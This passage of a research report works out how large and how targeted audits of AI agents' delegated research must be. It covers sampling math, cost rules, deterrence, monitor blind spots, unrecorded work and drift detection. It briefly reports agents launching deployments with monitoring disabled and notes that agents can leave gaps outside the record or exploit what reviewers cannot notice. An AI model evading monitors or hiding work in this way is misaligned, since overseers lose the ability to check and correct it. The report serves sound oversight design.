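| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

On this basis, Bodkin and colleagues call 17 audits a quarter a modest budget that gives good confidence. These numbers come from setting s = 1 in the formula, which assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If auditors recognised only half, 35 audits would be needed instead of 17. Bodkin and colleagues also assume that auditors choose contributions at random and that failures are independent, and neither condition is easy to arrange.

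The 25% row suits the main concern of Bodkin and colleagues, a widespread loss of understanding, but is much less useful for finding rare problems. At a failure rate of 1%, the formula requires 459 audits for a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, which would take a team doing 17 a quarter nearly seven years. Bodkin and colleagues accept that at low failure rates auditors have to look for warning signs instead of relying on chance.

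An audit that catches one fault can also leave most of the others in place. A perfect reviewer who reads 299 of the 4,000 changes will find about three faults on average and leave about 37 in the changes that weren't read. This kind of audit can warn the company of a problem, but its value depends on what the company does after the warning.

### Setting an upper limit after a clean audit

Suppose the researcher reads her 80 changes and finds nothing wrong. She can't conclude that the other 3,920 are sound, but she can calculate how bad they might plausibly be. She needs the same equation as before, solved for p instead of n. The usual convention is to find the fault rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

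(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Because ln(0.05) is very close to −3, the solution for all but small samples is about

p = 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and reports that regulators require drug companies to use it to estimate how common a side effect could still be when it hasn't occurred in trials. For example, a trial of 300 patients with no cases of liver damage is compatible with a rate of up to 1%.

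The researcher's 80 clean audits give an upper limit of 3.75%, or 150 faulty changes. This is nearly four times the true number, 40, but a sample of 80 can't give a lower limit. Even a perfect reviewer would find none of the 40 faults in 45% of such samples.

A clean result is also weak evidence if the reviewer couldn't have found a fault. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before relying on a count of zero. For an audit, the formula includes s, the share of faults the reviewer notices, and the limit becomes 3 ÷ (ns). If the researcher notices half of the faults in the changes she reads, her 80 clean audits rule out only fault rates above 7.5%, or more than 300 faulty changes.

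In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents carry out a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments, on how well people and AI perform together. The agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the numbers, ending with 1,955 results from 420 papers. A separate agent, built on another company's model, then checked the numbers from 30 randomly chosen papers and found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size. This result is less reassuring than it first appears, because the check covered only about 7% of the papers.

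By the rule of three, up to 10% of the papers could still contain such an error, which is about 42 of the 420. If the checking agent notices only half of such errors, the limit doubles to 20%, or about 84 papers. The calculation uses the 30 papers rather than their roughly 140 results because an agent that misreads a table may well get several results wrong at once. Using results would lower the limit to about 2% (3 ÷ 140), but this would be valid only if errors within a paper were independent.

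The zero also covers only part of the work. The checking agent disagreed with 10% of the decisions about which abstracts to keep and 17% of the decisions about which full papers to include, although these were borderline cases and papers it couldn't open. The three researchers checked 30 papers per stage themselves, but they describe this as a "sanity check" and call for larger independent audits. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that agreement between two AI agents doesn't establish that either is right. This applies to s, because two models can miss the same errors.

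Measuring s requires a different kind of sample from measuring p. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the example of 1,000 items, of which 20 are defective. A random sample of 100 would typically contain two defects. If the reviewer misses one, the measured sensitivity drops from 100% to 50%, so the result is almost meaningless. Jarmak instead samples 40 defective, 40 routine and 40 borderline items, then reweights the results to reflect how common each kind is. One miss among 40 defects lowers the measured sensitivity by only 2.5 percentage points. However, somebody has to know beforehand which items are defective.

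### Spending as little as possible

A company could also choose its audit rate by cost. Let k₁ be the cost of reviewing one unit and k₂ the cost of a fault that gets through. If people review a share f of the work, the expected cost per unit is

f·k₁ + (1 − f·s)·p·k₂

The first term is what the company spends on review. The second is what it loses to faults, both in the work nobody read and in the work where the reviewer missed them. Each extra unit of review costs k₁ and saves s·p·k₂ on average, whatever the value of f. So if the first review is worth doing, the last one is too, and if the first isn't, none are. With a perfect reviewer, the company should read everything when

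p > k₁ ÷ k₂

and nothing when p is lower. With an imperfect one, the threshold rises to k₁ ÷ (s·k₂).

This is the all-or-none rule of W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who worked on quality in manufacturing. If reviewing a change costs $50, reviewing all 4,000 costs $200,000. At p = 1%, the threshold is a cost of $5,000 per missed fault. The table compares one case below this threshold with one above it, assuming a perfect reviewer.

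| Cost of each missed fault | Read none | Read half | Read all |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $80,000 | $140,000 | $200,000 |
| $20,000 | $800,000 | $500,000 | $200,000 |

Reading half is never the cheapest option. It is a compromise between a better choice and a worse one.

Deming developed his rule for factories. According to SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material*, his analysis requires that the company is considering a single part, that it tests the final product before shipping, that the product fails this test if and only if the part is defective, and that replacement parts are available. Under these conditions, the company always finds out about a missed defect and pays for a repair. Delegated research often has no such final test. A wrong answer in the evaluation suite might distort decisions about several models before anyone notices, so nobody can put a firm figure on k₂.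 When k₂ could be enormous, the rule favours reading every transcript even at a very low fault rate, but companies with tens of millions of transcripts can't do that.

For some work, the rule gives a clear answer despite this uncertainty. Without human help, OpenAI's agents fail at 54% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. At that rate, reviewing every result is worthwhile unless the burden of a review is more than about half the harm from a missed failure. Skipping reviews becomes plausible only when agents are far more reliable or when failures are obvious without a review.

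The rule can also justify partial review when missed faults cost more in some changes than in others. Suppose 200 of the 4,000 changes affect the scoring code, where a missed fault costs $100,000, and a missed fault elsewhere costs $2,000. At the same 1% fault rate, the researcher should read all 200 scoring changes and none of the rest. Her overall audit rate is 5% because she applies the all-or-none rule to each group separately.

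### Sampling to learn the fault rate

Deming's rule never calls for random sampling as long as the company knows p. Deming drew this conclusion himself, and in *Out of the Crisis* (1986) he attacked acceptance sampling, in which a buyer inspects part of a shipment to decide whether to accept or reject the whole. According to Michel Baudin's blog (2017), Deming thought the practice wasted money and guaranteed that some customers would get defective products. Baudin describes the alternative of accepting shipments from trusted suppliers without inspection and inspecting everything from new or doubtful suppliers until they improve.

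Sampling is justified as a way for a company that delegates research to estimate p, the share of work that is faulty. The sample has to be large enough to show whether p is above or below the threshold. If the threshold is 1%, the rule of three requires about 300 audits, all without faults, before the company can be 95% confident that p is below it and stop reading the work. Agents change every few months, so the company has to estimate p again for each new agent, as a buyer would for a new supplier.

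*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives a procedure for deciding which AI answers a company can release unread. One AI system proposes an answer and a second scores it. If the score is too low, the first tries again. The company can vary the score an answer needs and the number of attempts, and each combination is a possible release rule. Human experts then judge a set of trial answers that passed the AI check, and a statistical test determines which rules keep the error rate below a chosen tolerance. The company adopts whichever of those rules releases the most answers and sends the remaining answers to an expert.

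The test approves a rule when the experts find so few errors in the sample that the result would be unlikely if the true error rate were at the tolerance. To approve a single rule at a 5% tolerance with 95% confidence, the company needs 59 judged answers with no errors, 93 with one error or 124 with two. Testing many rules on the same data makes it more likely that one will pass by chance, so Cho and Sun apply a stricter standard when they compare several.

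They tested this on questions about financial reports, with a tolerance of 5%. The share of new questions that the system could answer without review rose from 2.50% to 24.17% as expert judgements accumulated, while the error rate among released answers stayed around 1.20%. Simpler rules based on consistently high scores from the AI checker either exceeded the 5% tolerance or released at most 1.30% of the answers. The share started low more because there were few expert judgements than because the answers were bad, and at the end experts still had to review about three quarters of the questions.

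The guarantee holds only if the experts' verdicts are correct and the two AI systems and the mix of questions stay the same. Cho and Sun point out that such verdicts are harder to get elsewhere. Checking a mathematical proof can require serious mathematical work, and code can pass many tests and still be wrong in cases they don't cover. Much AI research is hard to check for both reasons.

An older method keeps learning after the work has begun. Harold Dodge published it in 1943 for factories that produce a continuous stream of items instead of separate batches. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) sets out the steps:

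1. The inspector examines every item until a chosen number in a row, i, are free of defects.
2. She then examines only a fraction f of the items.
3. As soon as she finds a defect, she goes back to examining every item.

Some algebra shows how much she ends up reading. If p is constant and she notices every fault, a period of full inspection lasts (1 − (1 − p)^i) ÷ (p(1 − p)^i) items on average, and a period of sampling lasts 1 ÷ (fp). Over a long run, the share she examines is

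f ÷ (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i)

If the reviewer misses some faults, ps replaces p in this formula, because she returns to full inspection only when she notices a fault. The table uses i = 100 and f = 5%, and assumes that she corrects every fault she catches.

| Fault rate in the work | Share read, s = 1 | Faults left, s = 1 | Share read, s = 0.5 | Faults left, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.5% | 0.09% | 5.2% | 0.10% |
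| 1% | 12.6% | 0.87% | 8.0% | 0.96% |
| 5% | 89.9% | 0.51% | 39.8% | 4.0% |

Under this plan, a perfect reviewer reads little when the work is good and nearly everything when it is bad, without having to know the fault rate p in advance. In the long run, the share of work that still contains a fault after review never exceeds about 1.5%, however bad the original work is. A reviewer who misses half of the faults loses most of this protection when the work is bad. At a 5% fault rate, she leaves eight times as many faults as the perfect reviewer, partly because she misses them and partly because she returns to full inspection less often.

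These figures also hold only if the process is in "statistical control". Derman, Johns and Lieberman, in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, define this as every item having the same probability of being defective, independent of the other items. They derive quality limits that don't rely on this assumption, using modified versions of Dodge's plan that change what the inspector does after finding a defect. A project isn't in statistical control if the agent's mistakes build on one another or if a new model takes over halfway through.

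Step 3 is the practical obstacle for AI companies, because it requires reviewers to return to reading everything. At OpenAI, agents do about 46 hours of work for each researcher's eight-hour day, so nobody could read it all as fast as the agents produce it. A Dodge plan for delegated research must therefore include slowing the agents down or stopping them until the reviewers catch up.

### Deterring violations

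Up to this point p has been a fact about the work that the audit doesn't affect. If someone chooses whether to break a rule, the prospect of an audit may change the choice. Game theorists study this situation as an inspection game. Let g be what the violator gains if nobody notices. The letter c, which stood for a detection probability earlier, now stands for the penalty if somebody does. An audit catches the violation with probability fs, so the violator can expect

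(1 − fs)·g − fs·c

A violator who cares only about this expected gain will comply when it is zero or less. The threshold is

fs = g ÷ (g + c)

If the penalty equals the gain from a violation, the audit has to catch half of all violations to deter them. If the penalty is nine times the gain, catching 10% is enough. That means auditing 10% of the work if the reviewer notices every violation in it, and 20% if the reviewer notices half. If s, the share of violations the reviewer notices in audited work, is below the required catch rate, even auditing all the work won't deter violations.

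Deterrence, unlike detection, depends on the share of work that people read, because a violator cares about the risk to one particular piece of work. The researcher who reads 80 of 4,000 changes audits 2% of them. With s = 0.5, she catches 1% of violations, so the penalty has to be 99 times the gain to deter violations. If the agent made 4 million changes, 80 audits would have the same 33% chance of finding a fault, but the penalty would have to be about 100,000 times the gain.

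A company also has to keep auditing after the violations stop. Once everyone complies, reviews find nothing and look like a waste of money, but if the company cuts them, breaking the rules becomes worthwhile again. When neither side can commit in advance, some violations continue in equilibrium, at a rate of k₁ ÷ (s·k₂). This equals Deming's threshold, the fault rate at which a review is just worth its cost. A company can do better by fixing its audit rate beforehand and sticking to it, but it then has to keep paying for audits that rarely catch anything.

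It isn't obvious what would count as a penalty for an AI agent. A company can reject its work, end the run, restrict its permissions or stop using the model. These measures protect the company, but they deter the agent only if the model takes them into account when choosing what to do. There is no accepted way to measure what such outcomes are worth to a language model, so g and c have no clear values for an AI agent.

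The formula applies more literally during training, when a model receives numerical rewards and training tends to strengthen whatever earns more on average. If a shortcut earns one extra point when it goes unnoticed and reviewers catch it 20% of the time, the deduction must be more than four points for the shortcut to earn less on average than working without it. This is true whether or not the model fears anything. But such training only discourages violations that reviewers can notice, and the model could still commit the ones they can't.

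Bodkin and colleagues propose penalties for people, which are easier to define. When contributors can't explain their work, the company has to pause any release that depends on it, and a unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release. Bodkin and colleagues don't want individuals to face discipline or worse performance reviews, so the penalty for each person is mainly the delay. They still expect some deterrent effect, citing a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

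If a researcher saves ten hours by approving a contribution she doesn't understand, and would lose 90 hours by failing an audit, auditors need to catch one such case in ten to remove the incentive. If auditors never miss a case, 17 audits a quarter are enough for a company that produces 170 contributions in that time. At 1,000 contributions, the same 17 audits would be enough only if she lost about 580 hours by failing one.

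Deterrence doesn't prevent honest mistakes. An agent that misreads its instructions, or whose work drifts, doesn't choose the error or gain from it. A company whose faults are mostly honest mistakes should base its audit rate on detection or cost, although the threat of an audit might still persuade its researchers to read more carefully.

### Working back from a reliability target

A company may instead decide how often the final result has to be right, counting both the work that people review and the work they accept unread. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, from the AI data company Scale AI, developed a method for this, called Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY). If people review a share f of the cases, the reliability of the whole system is

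R = (1 − f)·a + f·h

where a is the success rate among the cases they accept unread and h is the success rate among those they review. The company looks for the cheapest way of choosing cases that brings R up to its target.

Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits. In each audit, an agent received a patient's record and a question, such as whether the patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It gave one of four verdicts and its confidence as a percentage. Cases below a confidence cutoff went to a human reviewer. The team chose each system's cutoff using half of the cases, aiming for 81% reliability to leave a margin. They then tested the cutoff on the other half, and a system qualified if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its reliability was at least 76%.

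OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases to qualify, and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. The difference came from how well each system's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4. As a result, the answers that people accepted unread were right about 84% of the time for Sonnet 5 and 78% for GPT-5.4.

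Random review would have been much less efficient, requiring people to review nearly half of the cases for either system to reach the team's 81% target. A good signal about which work to read can therefore matter as much as a more accurate agent for reaching a reliability target.

This method can distort comparisons between systems at a single reliability target. GLM-5.2 needed review of 10.9% of cases and had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but it didn't qualify because the lower end of its range was 72.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, so no cutoff was usable except sending every case to a person. These distortions don't explain Sonnet 5's advantage over GPT-5.4, because Sonnet 5 had higher estimated reliability and also needed less review.

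A larger uncertainty is h, the success rate of people on the cases they receive, which nobody measured. Chatrath and colleagues assumed it was 90%, so no system could reach a target above that, however good the agent was. They also calculated the lowest human success rate at which each system would still qualify. This was 67.7% for Sonnet 5, 80.5% for GPT-5.4 and 89.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Sonnet 5 would therefore still qualify if reviewers did much worse than assumed, but GPT-5.6 Luna could fail to qualify if they did only slightly worse.

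The method would be difficult to apply to delegated research. The clinical questions had reference answers, so the team could calculate *a* directly. They were also separate cases, and each agent had finished before anyone decided whether to review its work. A research agent that works for three weeks produces thousands of connected steps, and a reviewer who intervenes halfway changes the steps that follow. Chatrath and colleagues allow for such interventions in their framework, but a company would have to run or simulate each review policy to measure its reliability, instead of replaying saved results.

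No AI laboratory appears to have published a calculation of its audit rate using any of these methods. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much their agents do and how often people intervene, but according to Bodkin and colleagues, neither has proposed a threshold for those figures at which it would limit the work. Reviewers at each company read roughly fifty cases a week, which may be all they have time for.

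## When audited samples say little about the whole

The formulas for sample size assume that the researcher picks the changes she audits at random from everything the agent did. At AI companies, an automated monitor usually decides what the safety reviewers read, and this limits what they can learn from it.

### What reviewers can learn from flagged work

Suppose a monitor flags 100 of the 4,000 changes to the evaluation suite, and the researcher reads all 100 and finds 20 faults. She now knows that a fifth of the flags were right, but she can't learn from the flagged changes how many faults the monitor missed. If the other 3,900 changes contain 20 faults, the monitor caught half of all faults, but if they contain 400, it caught fewer than one in twenty.

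To tell these cases apart, she has to read a random sample of the unflagged changes. Even 30 would help. If she recognises every fault she reads, the sample has a 96% chance of including at least one when 400 faults remain and a 14% chance when 20 remain. She can then estimate the total number of faults by multiplying the sample's fault rate by 3,900 and adding the 20 faults she already counted.

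At Anthropic's scale, such a sample would have to be much larger, because the monitor flags only one or two transcripts in a thousand. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses no more bad transcripts than the number it flags, reviewers would have to read 1,500 to 3,000 random unflagged transcripts and find nothing wrong. At the current fifty a week, this would take 30 to 60 weeks, or twice as long if they noticed only half the faults. The fifty cases are the highest-priority flags rather than a random sample of them, so they probably make the monitor look more accurate than it is.

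Medical researchers have tested how well flags separate good work from bad. A large clinical trial runs at many hospitals, called sites, and organisers send monitors to check that staff follow the protocol and record results correctly. To save money, some organisers visit only sites flagged for signs of trouble that can be seen remotely, such as late forms. Stenning, Cragg and colleagues (2018) examined this practice in three large cancer trials in *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*. Their study, TEMPER, paired 42 flagged sites with 42 unflagged ones that had been in the trial for about as long and had similar numbers of patients. Monitors visited them all.

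The monitors found a new major or critical problem at 88.1% of the flagged sites and 81.0% of the unflagged ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many of these problems concerned re-consent, in which patients sign a new form after the organisers update the information about a drug. Before the first analysis, a committee that didn't know which sites were flagged had recommended a second comparison that left out re-consent problems. There the gap was much clearer, at 85.7% of flagged sites against 59.5% of unflagged ones.

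The flags were therefore informative, but organisers who visited only flagged sites could have missed most of the sites with serious problems. If 20 sites in 100 had flags and the unflagged sites in TEMPER were typical, about 17 flagged sites and 48 unflagged ones would have a serious problem, even without counting re-consent. Only three of the warning signs had a modest link with what monitors found, and one of those was a general sense of concern among the trial's staff. An AI monitor that reads whole transcripts has much more information than a count of late forms provides, so it may do better. To find out, a company would need to check unflagged work, as TEMPER did.

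### Faults that copies of a model share

Random selection also matters because faults often come in groups. Imagine that 100 copies of one model work on the evaluation suite in parallel, making 40 changes each, and that one copy misreads its instructions and gets all 40 wrong, so 1% of all the changes are faulty. A researcher who draws 80 changes at random from the whole pool has a 55% chance of including a faulty one. If she instead reads all 80 changes made by two of the copies, her chance is only 2%.

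Statisticians describe this loss with an effective sample size:

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

Here n is the number of units people read, m is the number they read from each group, and ρ measures how alike the units in a group are, from 0 when faults are independent to 1 when each group is either all faulty or all sound. In the example ρ is 1, so the 80 changes give only as much information as 80 ÷ 40 = 2 independent ones.

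For hospitals, the correlation is much weaker. When planning their study of trial monitoring, *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*, Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) assumed that ρ among patients at the same site would lie between 0.033 and 0.09. The final sample was 1,618 patients at 156 sites, equivalent to about 880 independent patients if ρ is 0.09. Two copies of a model share much more than two patients at a hospital do, but their faults also depend on the tasks they receive, so ρ for AI agents could vary widely.

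Reading whole sessions helps because a change often makes sense only in context. Reading a short passage from each of many sessions keeps some of that context and most of the statistical benefit of sampling widely.

A random sample from the whole pool of changes accounts for shared faults in existing work, but not in future work. If the researcher reads 300 random changes from last month and finds nothing wrong, the 1% limit holds for that month even if all the copies have the same weaknesses. But if every copy would mishandle a new file format, they could all start making that mistake on the day the company adopts it. A thousand human researchers would be unlikely to fail together like this. Clean audits of a thousand copies are therefore closer to a long record for one worker than to records for a thousand workers. One advantage of shared faults is that somebody who finds one knows what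 to search for in the rest of the work.

A reviewer's misses can also be correlated. The earlier calculations with s = 0.5 assumed that she notices each fault independently with that probability. But s would also be 0.5 if she always recognised half of the kinds of fault and never recognised the rest. If all the faults are of one kind, her chance of catching even one of them never rises above 50%, however many changes she reads.

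### When a few faults do most of the harm

A fault rate counts a mislabelled question and a broken scoring function equally. In the earlier cost example, each missed fault cost $100,000 if it was in one of the 200 changes to the scoring code and $2,000 if it was in one of the other 3,800 changes. A random sample of 80 of the 4,000 changes would include about four scoring changes, and each scoring change would have a 2% chance of being sampled.

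Financial auditors face the same problem with a ledger that contains a few very large payments, and they often solve it by sampling dollars instead of entries. Applied to the evaluation suite, their method works like this:

1. The researcher adds up what a fault in each change would cost, which comes to $27.6 million.
2. She divides the total by the 80 audits she can afford, which gives a step of $345,000.
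3. She lists the changes with a running total of their costs, picks a random starting point within the first step, and reads the change she lands on after every further $345,000.

Each scoring change now has a 29% chance of being selected, and each other change has a 0.6% chance. The sample contains about 58 scoring changes and 22 others. She would be certain to read any change that could cost more than $345,000.

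Weighting the sample by cost also makes a clean result more informative. When she sampled changes with equal probability, 80 clean audits were consistent with as many as 150 faulty changes, which would cost $15 million if they were all in the scoring code. If she finds no faults in 80 changes sampled in proportion to cost, the same rule of three limits the loss to 3.75% of $27.6 million, or about $1 million. Both limits assume that she recognises every fault she reads.

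The method's weakness is that somebody has to estimate how much harm a fault would do before reading the change. Financial auditors can see the size of a payment in the ledger, but the importance of a research step may become clear only months later. If the agent's own description determines the sampling weight, a change that the agent wrongly describes as minor will rarely reach a reviewer.

In the ADAMON study, Brosteanu and colleagues tested a similar idea, which was to concentrate monitoring on the most important data and the most troubled sites. They randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 academic trials to either extensive or risk-adapted monitoring. Under extensive monitoring, monitors checked all the data for every patient against the medical records. Under risk-adapted monitoring, they confirmed that every patient existed and had consented, but generally checked other key data for only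 20% to 50% of patients, depending on the trial's risks and the site's performance. Independent auditors who didn't know which type of monitoring a site had received later examined the patients' files.

The auditors found at least one major fault for 64.2% of patients under extensive monitoring and 59.2% under risk-adapted monitoring. After adjusting for differences between trials and sites, Brosteanu and colleagues estimated a difference of −0.04 in the log-odds of a fault, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.40 to 0.33. The whole interval was below 0.60, the largest increase they had decided in advance to tolerate. Extensive monitoring took 2.7 times as long on site, and at best it could have reduced the share of patients with a fault by 8.2 percentage points.

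Partial checking also gave the organisers an accurate idea of how common problems were. Monitors reported problems for 64.1% of the patients they fully checked under the risk-adapted regime and 62.0% under the extensive one. But neither regime seemed to prevent problems, since patients who joined a site later didn't have consistently fewer.

These results are less reassuring for rare faults. An increase of 0.33 in the log-odds would raise a fault rate of 1% to about 1.4%, so the study can't rule out that risk-adapted monitoring leaves over a third more faults when faults are rare. ADAMON also excluded high-risk trials, because risk-adapted monitoring is almost as thorough as extensive monitoring for those trials. So it supports reading less when the stakes are low or moderate.

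### Work that never reaches the record

Reviewers can sample only recorded work. The monitoring figures from Anthropic and OpenAI leave out some platforms, and Pistillo and colleagues add that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled. An agent can also leave a gap without meaning to hide anything, for instance by running a quick test on another machine and reporting only the final number. Even an audit of every recorded transcript would not establish an upper limit on the number of faults in unrecorded work.

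Clinical trials have the same difficulty with side effects. In *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials*, Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues (2014) point out that a missing measurement is easy to notice remotely because the protocol requires it. Nobody can expect a particular side effect, so the data look complete even if staff fail to report one. In the median study of the 926 analysed for this question, staff entered 7.5% of side effects within a day of a monitor checking the patient's records and 11.8% within a week. Monitors' visits probably prompted some of these entries, although slow laboratory results could explain others.

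ADAMON offers some support for this. Of the serious side effects that staff reported late or not at all, they never reported 18% under extensive monitoring and 31% under risk-adapted monitoring. The share of patients with a reporting fault was almost the same under both, so extensive monitoring seems to have turned some missing reports into late ones. Monitors could detect missing reports because the hospital kept medical records whether or not staff filled in the trial's forms.

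Auditors of delegated research need a record that the agent doesn't write, such as the computing bill. If the bill shows 10,000 hours of processor time and the recorded runs account for 9,200, somebody should find out what happened in the other 800. Financial auditors do the same when they start from delivery notes and look for the matching invoices, because checking invoices alone would not reveal a sale that was never invoiced.

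### When no single change is at fault

Even a perfect random sample of a complete record can miss a problem that isn't in any single entry. Suppose the evaluation suite begins with 500 questions about long documents. Over three weeks the agent removes 450 of them, one at a time, because each removal saves money and the remaining questions still test the same skill. A competent reviewer could approve any of these removals. The fault rate among individual changes is therefore zero, and the researcher could read all 4,000 changes in the record without rejecting one.

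The suite has nevertheless become much less precise. With 50 questions instead of 500, the margin of error on a score of 60% is about 14 points in either direction, up from about 4, so the company can no longer reliably tell a model that would score 60% from one that would score 70%.

In this case the researcher has to compare the whole suite with the original. She could count the questions in each category, or run a few fixed models on both versions and look at how much their scores vary. She would learn more from an hour of this than from weeks of reading individual changes.

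The error rate an audit finds can depend heavily on what the data are checked against. In clinical trials, staff at a site copy information from a patient's medical record to a form, and somebody then enters the form into a database. *Quantifying Data Quality for Clinical Trials Using Electronic Data Capture* collects published error rates from audits that compared databases with either the forms or the original records. Auditors found an average of 14 errors per 10,000 fields when they used the forms and 976, about seventy times as many, when they used the original records, because checking only against a form misses the errors staff made while filling it in.

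The two averages come from different studies, and the higher one comes mainly from patient registries, so the gap between them is larger than a single trial would find if it changed its reference. *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* reports on a more recent multi-hospital trial, where a check of 340,532 fields against original records found errors in 0.36%, or 36 per 10,000.

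Checking entries one by one can also distract auditors from larger questions. Sheetz and colleagues collected 1,376 major or critical findings from internal audits at eight drug companies. Only 11.4% concerned whether the reported data matched the source. Another 39.2% concerned the review of the source documents themselves, including whether they showed that staff had followed the protocol.

### Adding up small deviations

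Some deviations don't accumulate in the finished product, so even comparing it with the original may not reveal them. Suppose an agent runs 100 evaluations a day and normally has to drop about five because of technical failures. This number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. If the agent becomes slightly too willing to drop runs and discards nearly seven a day, the count is 0.8 standard deviations above normal. A common rule raises an alarm only above three standard deviations, which here means twelve dropped runs in a day, so discarding nearly seven every day would never trigger it.

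A cumulative-sum chart, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total instead:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

The total starts at zero. x(t) is the deviation from the reference at step t, measured in standard deviations, and k is an allowance that stops ordinary fluctuations from building up (it is unrelated to the costs k₁ and k₂). The total can't fall below zero, so a long run of good days doesn't hide a later run of bad ones.

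With k = 0.5 and a constant deviation of 0.8, the total rises by 0.3 at each step and first exceeds a standard alarm level of 4 at step 14, when it reaches 4.2. The researcher would get the alarm two weeks into the agent's three-week run.

Real measurements also vary at random. If x(t) follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1, the chart raises an alarm after about 12 steps on average, compared with about 72 for the three-standard-deviation rule. But it also gives false alarms more often, about once every 340 steps compared with once every 740 for the rule. A deviation smaller than k can go undetected for much longer, because the allowance cancels it out.

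The chart works only if the researcher can measure, at every step, something that changes when the work gets worse. She also needs to know its normal value and spread from a period when she had good reason to trust the work. The number of dropped runs meets these conditions, but the usefulness of a research idea probably doesn't. Even then, the chart would stay flat if an agent dropped the usual five runs but chose the wrong ones.

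As in the comparison of suites, the reference has to stay fixed while the agent works. But a new model may legitimately behave differently from the old one. Help Net Security describes this problem at AI companies, where monitors keep comparing a new model's behaviour with the old one's until somebody updates the rules. A company that changes models therefore has to set a new reference, which requires reading the new model's early work closely enough to know that it is sound.

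### How long faults continue before the first catch

A random audit that would eventually find a fault may do so too late. Each new unit of work leads to a catch only if it contains a fault, somebody audits it and the reviewer notices, which happens with probability fps. Otherwise the wait starts again. If D is the average number of units until the first catch, then

D = 1 + (1 − fps)·D

and therefore

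D = 1 ÷ (fps)

With an audit rate f of 2%, a fault rate p of 1% and a reviewer sensitivity s of 0.5, the agent makes an average of 10,000 changes before a reviewer catches a fault. That would take seven and a half weeks at its current pace. The agent runs for only three weeks and makes 4,000 changes, so it has a 67% chance of finishing before anyone catches a fault.

By the time reviewers first catch a fault, the agent has produced p × D = 1 ÷ (fs) faults on average, which is 100 in this example. The fault rate cancels out, so if a better agent makes faults half as often, the first catch takes twice as long and the agent has still produced about 100 faults by then. To reduce that number, the company has to audit a larger share of the work or help reviewers notice more faults.

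When reviewers have a fixed amount of time, a faster agent produces more faults before they catch one. Suppose the agent makes 40,000 changes in three weeks and the researcher still reads 80, so her audit rate falls to 0.2%. She still needs 200 audits on average to catch a fault, which takes seven and a half weeks. The agent produces about 1,000 faults in that time.

These figures assume that the researcher reads each selected change immediately. Pistillo and colleagues report that people at Anthropic almost always review a selected transcript within a week of the agent producing it. A sudden rise in flags could lengthen this delay considerably. If one incident produced 5,000 flags and people continued to read 50 a week, reading them all would take 100 weeks. They would presumably work faster in an emergency, but the company would have to decide whether the agents should keep working in the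 meantime.

### What carries over from clinical trials

The trial studies are useful for AI research because they tested partial checking against independent audits of real work. They support reading some unflagged work, and they suggest that organisers can learn how often problems occur without reading everything. Their conclusion that most missed errors do little harm is harder to apply to AI research.

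Organisers of clinical trials assign patients to treatments at random, so careless copying errors tend to affect all groups about equally. *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* compares fully checked data with the unchecked version for 533 patients at 75 hospitals and clinics. According to Sheetz and colleagues, most of the errors were random, and they neither differed systematically between the groups nor affected the trial's main conclusions. Most delegated research lacks the protection of random assignment. An agent trying to reduce costs can make hundreds of changes in the same direction, and nothing in the evaluation suite balances them out.

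Trial sites also have their own staff, whereas a company's agents may all run on the same model. Auditors in ADAMON found major faults for 61.6% of patients, so even a small sample would have revealed a problem, but a small sample usually reveals no faults when the fault rate is 1%.

The trial evidence is weakest on reviewer sensitivity, the share of errors that reviewers catch. In the median study that Sheetz and colleagues examined, checks against the source led to corrections in only 1.1% of the data, which they took as a sign that such checks add little. But the share of data that checkers correct is roughly the error rate times their sensitivity (p × s). A figure of 1.1% could mean that 1.1% of the data were wrong and the checkers found every error, or that 11% were wrong and they found a tenth. Sheetz and colleagues worked for drug companies and a software supplier, and drug companies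 stood to save money from fewer checks. *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* (Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 28 articles on the quality of these checks and found no absolute measure of their accuracy. It warns against reducing checks without knowing how many serious problems would go undetected.

ADAMON allows a rough estimate of how many problems monitors catch in one simple task, checking patients' consent. Monitors reported 432 consent problems, and auditors later found 76 more in cases the monitors had passed. If all the reported problems were real and the auditors missed none, the monitors caught 432 of 508, or 85%. Most of the consent problems the auditors found concerned the date beside a patient's signature, which is far easier to check than an agent's reason for dropping a run.

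## What human reviewers miss in the work they read

Checking a date is one of the easiest review tasks. People checking code that an agent wrote seem to catch far fewer than 85% of the faults. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Looks Fine to Me* with 36 people who each oversaw a coding agent through six short programming tasks.
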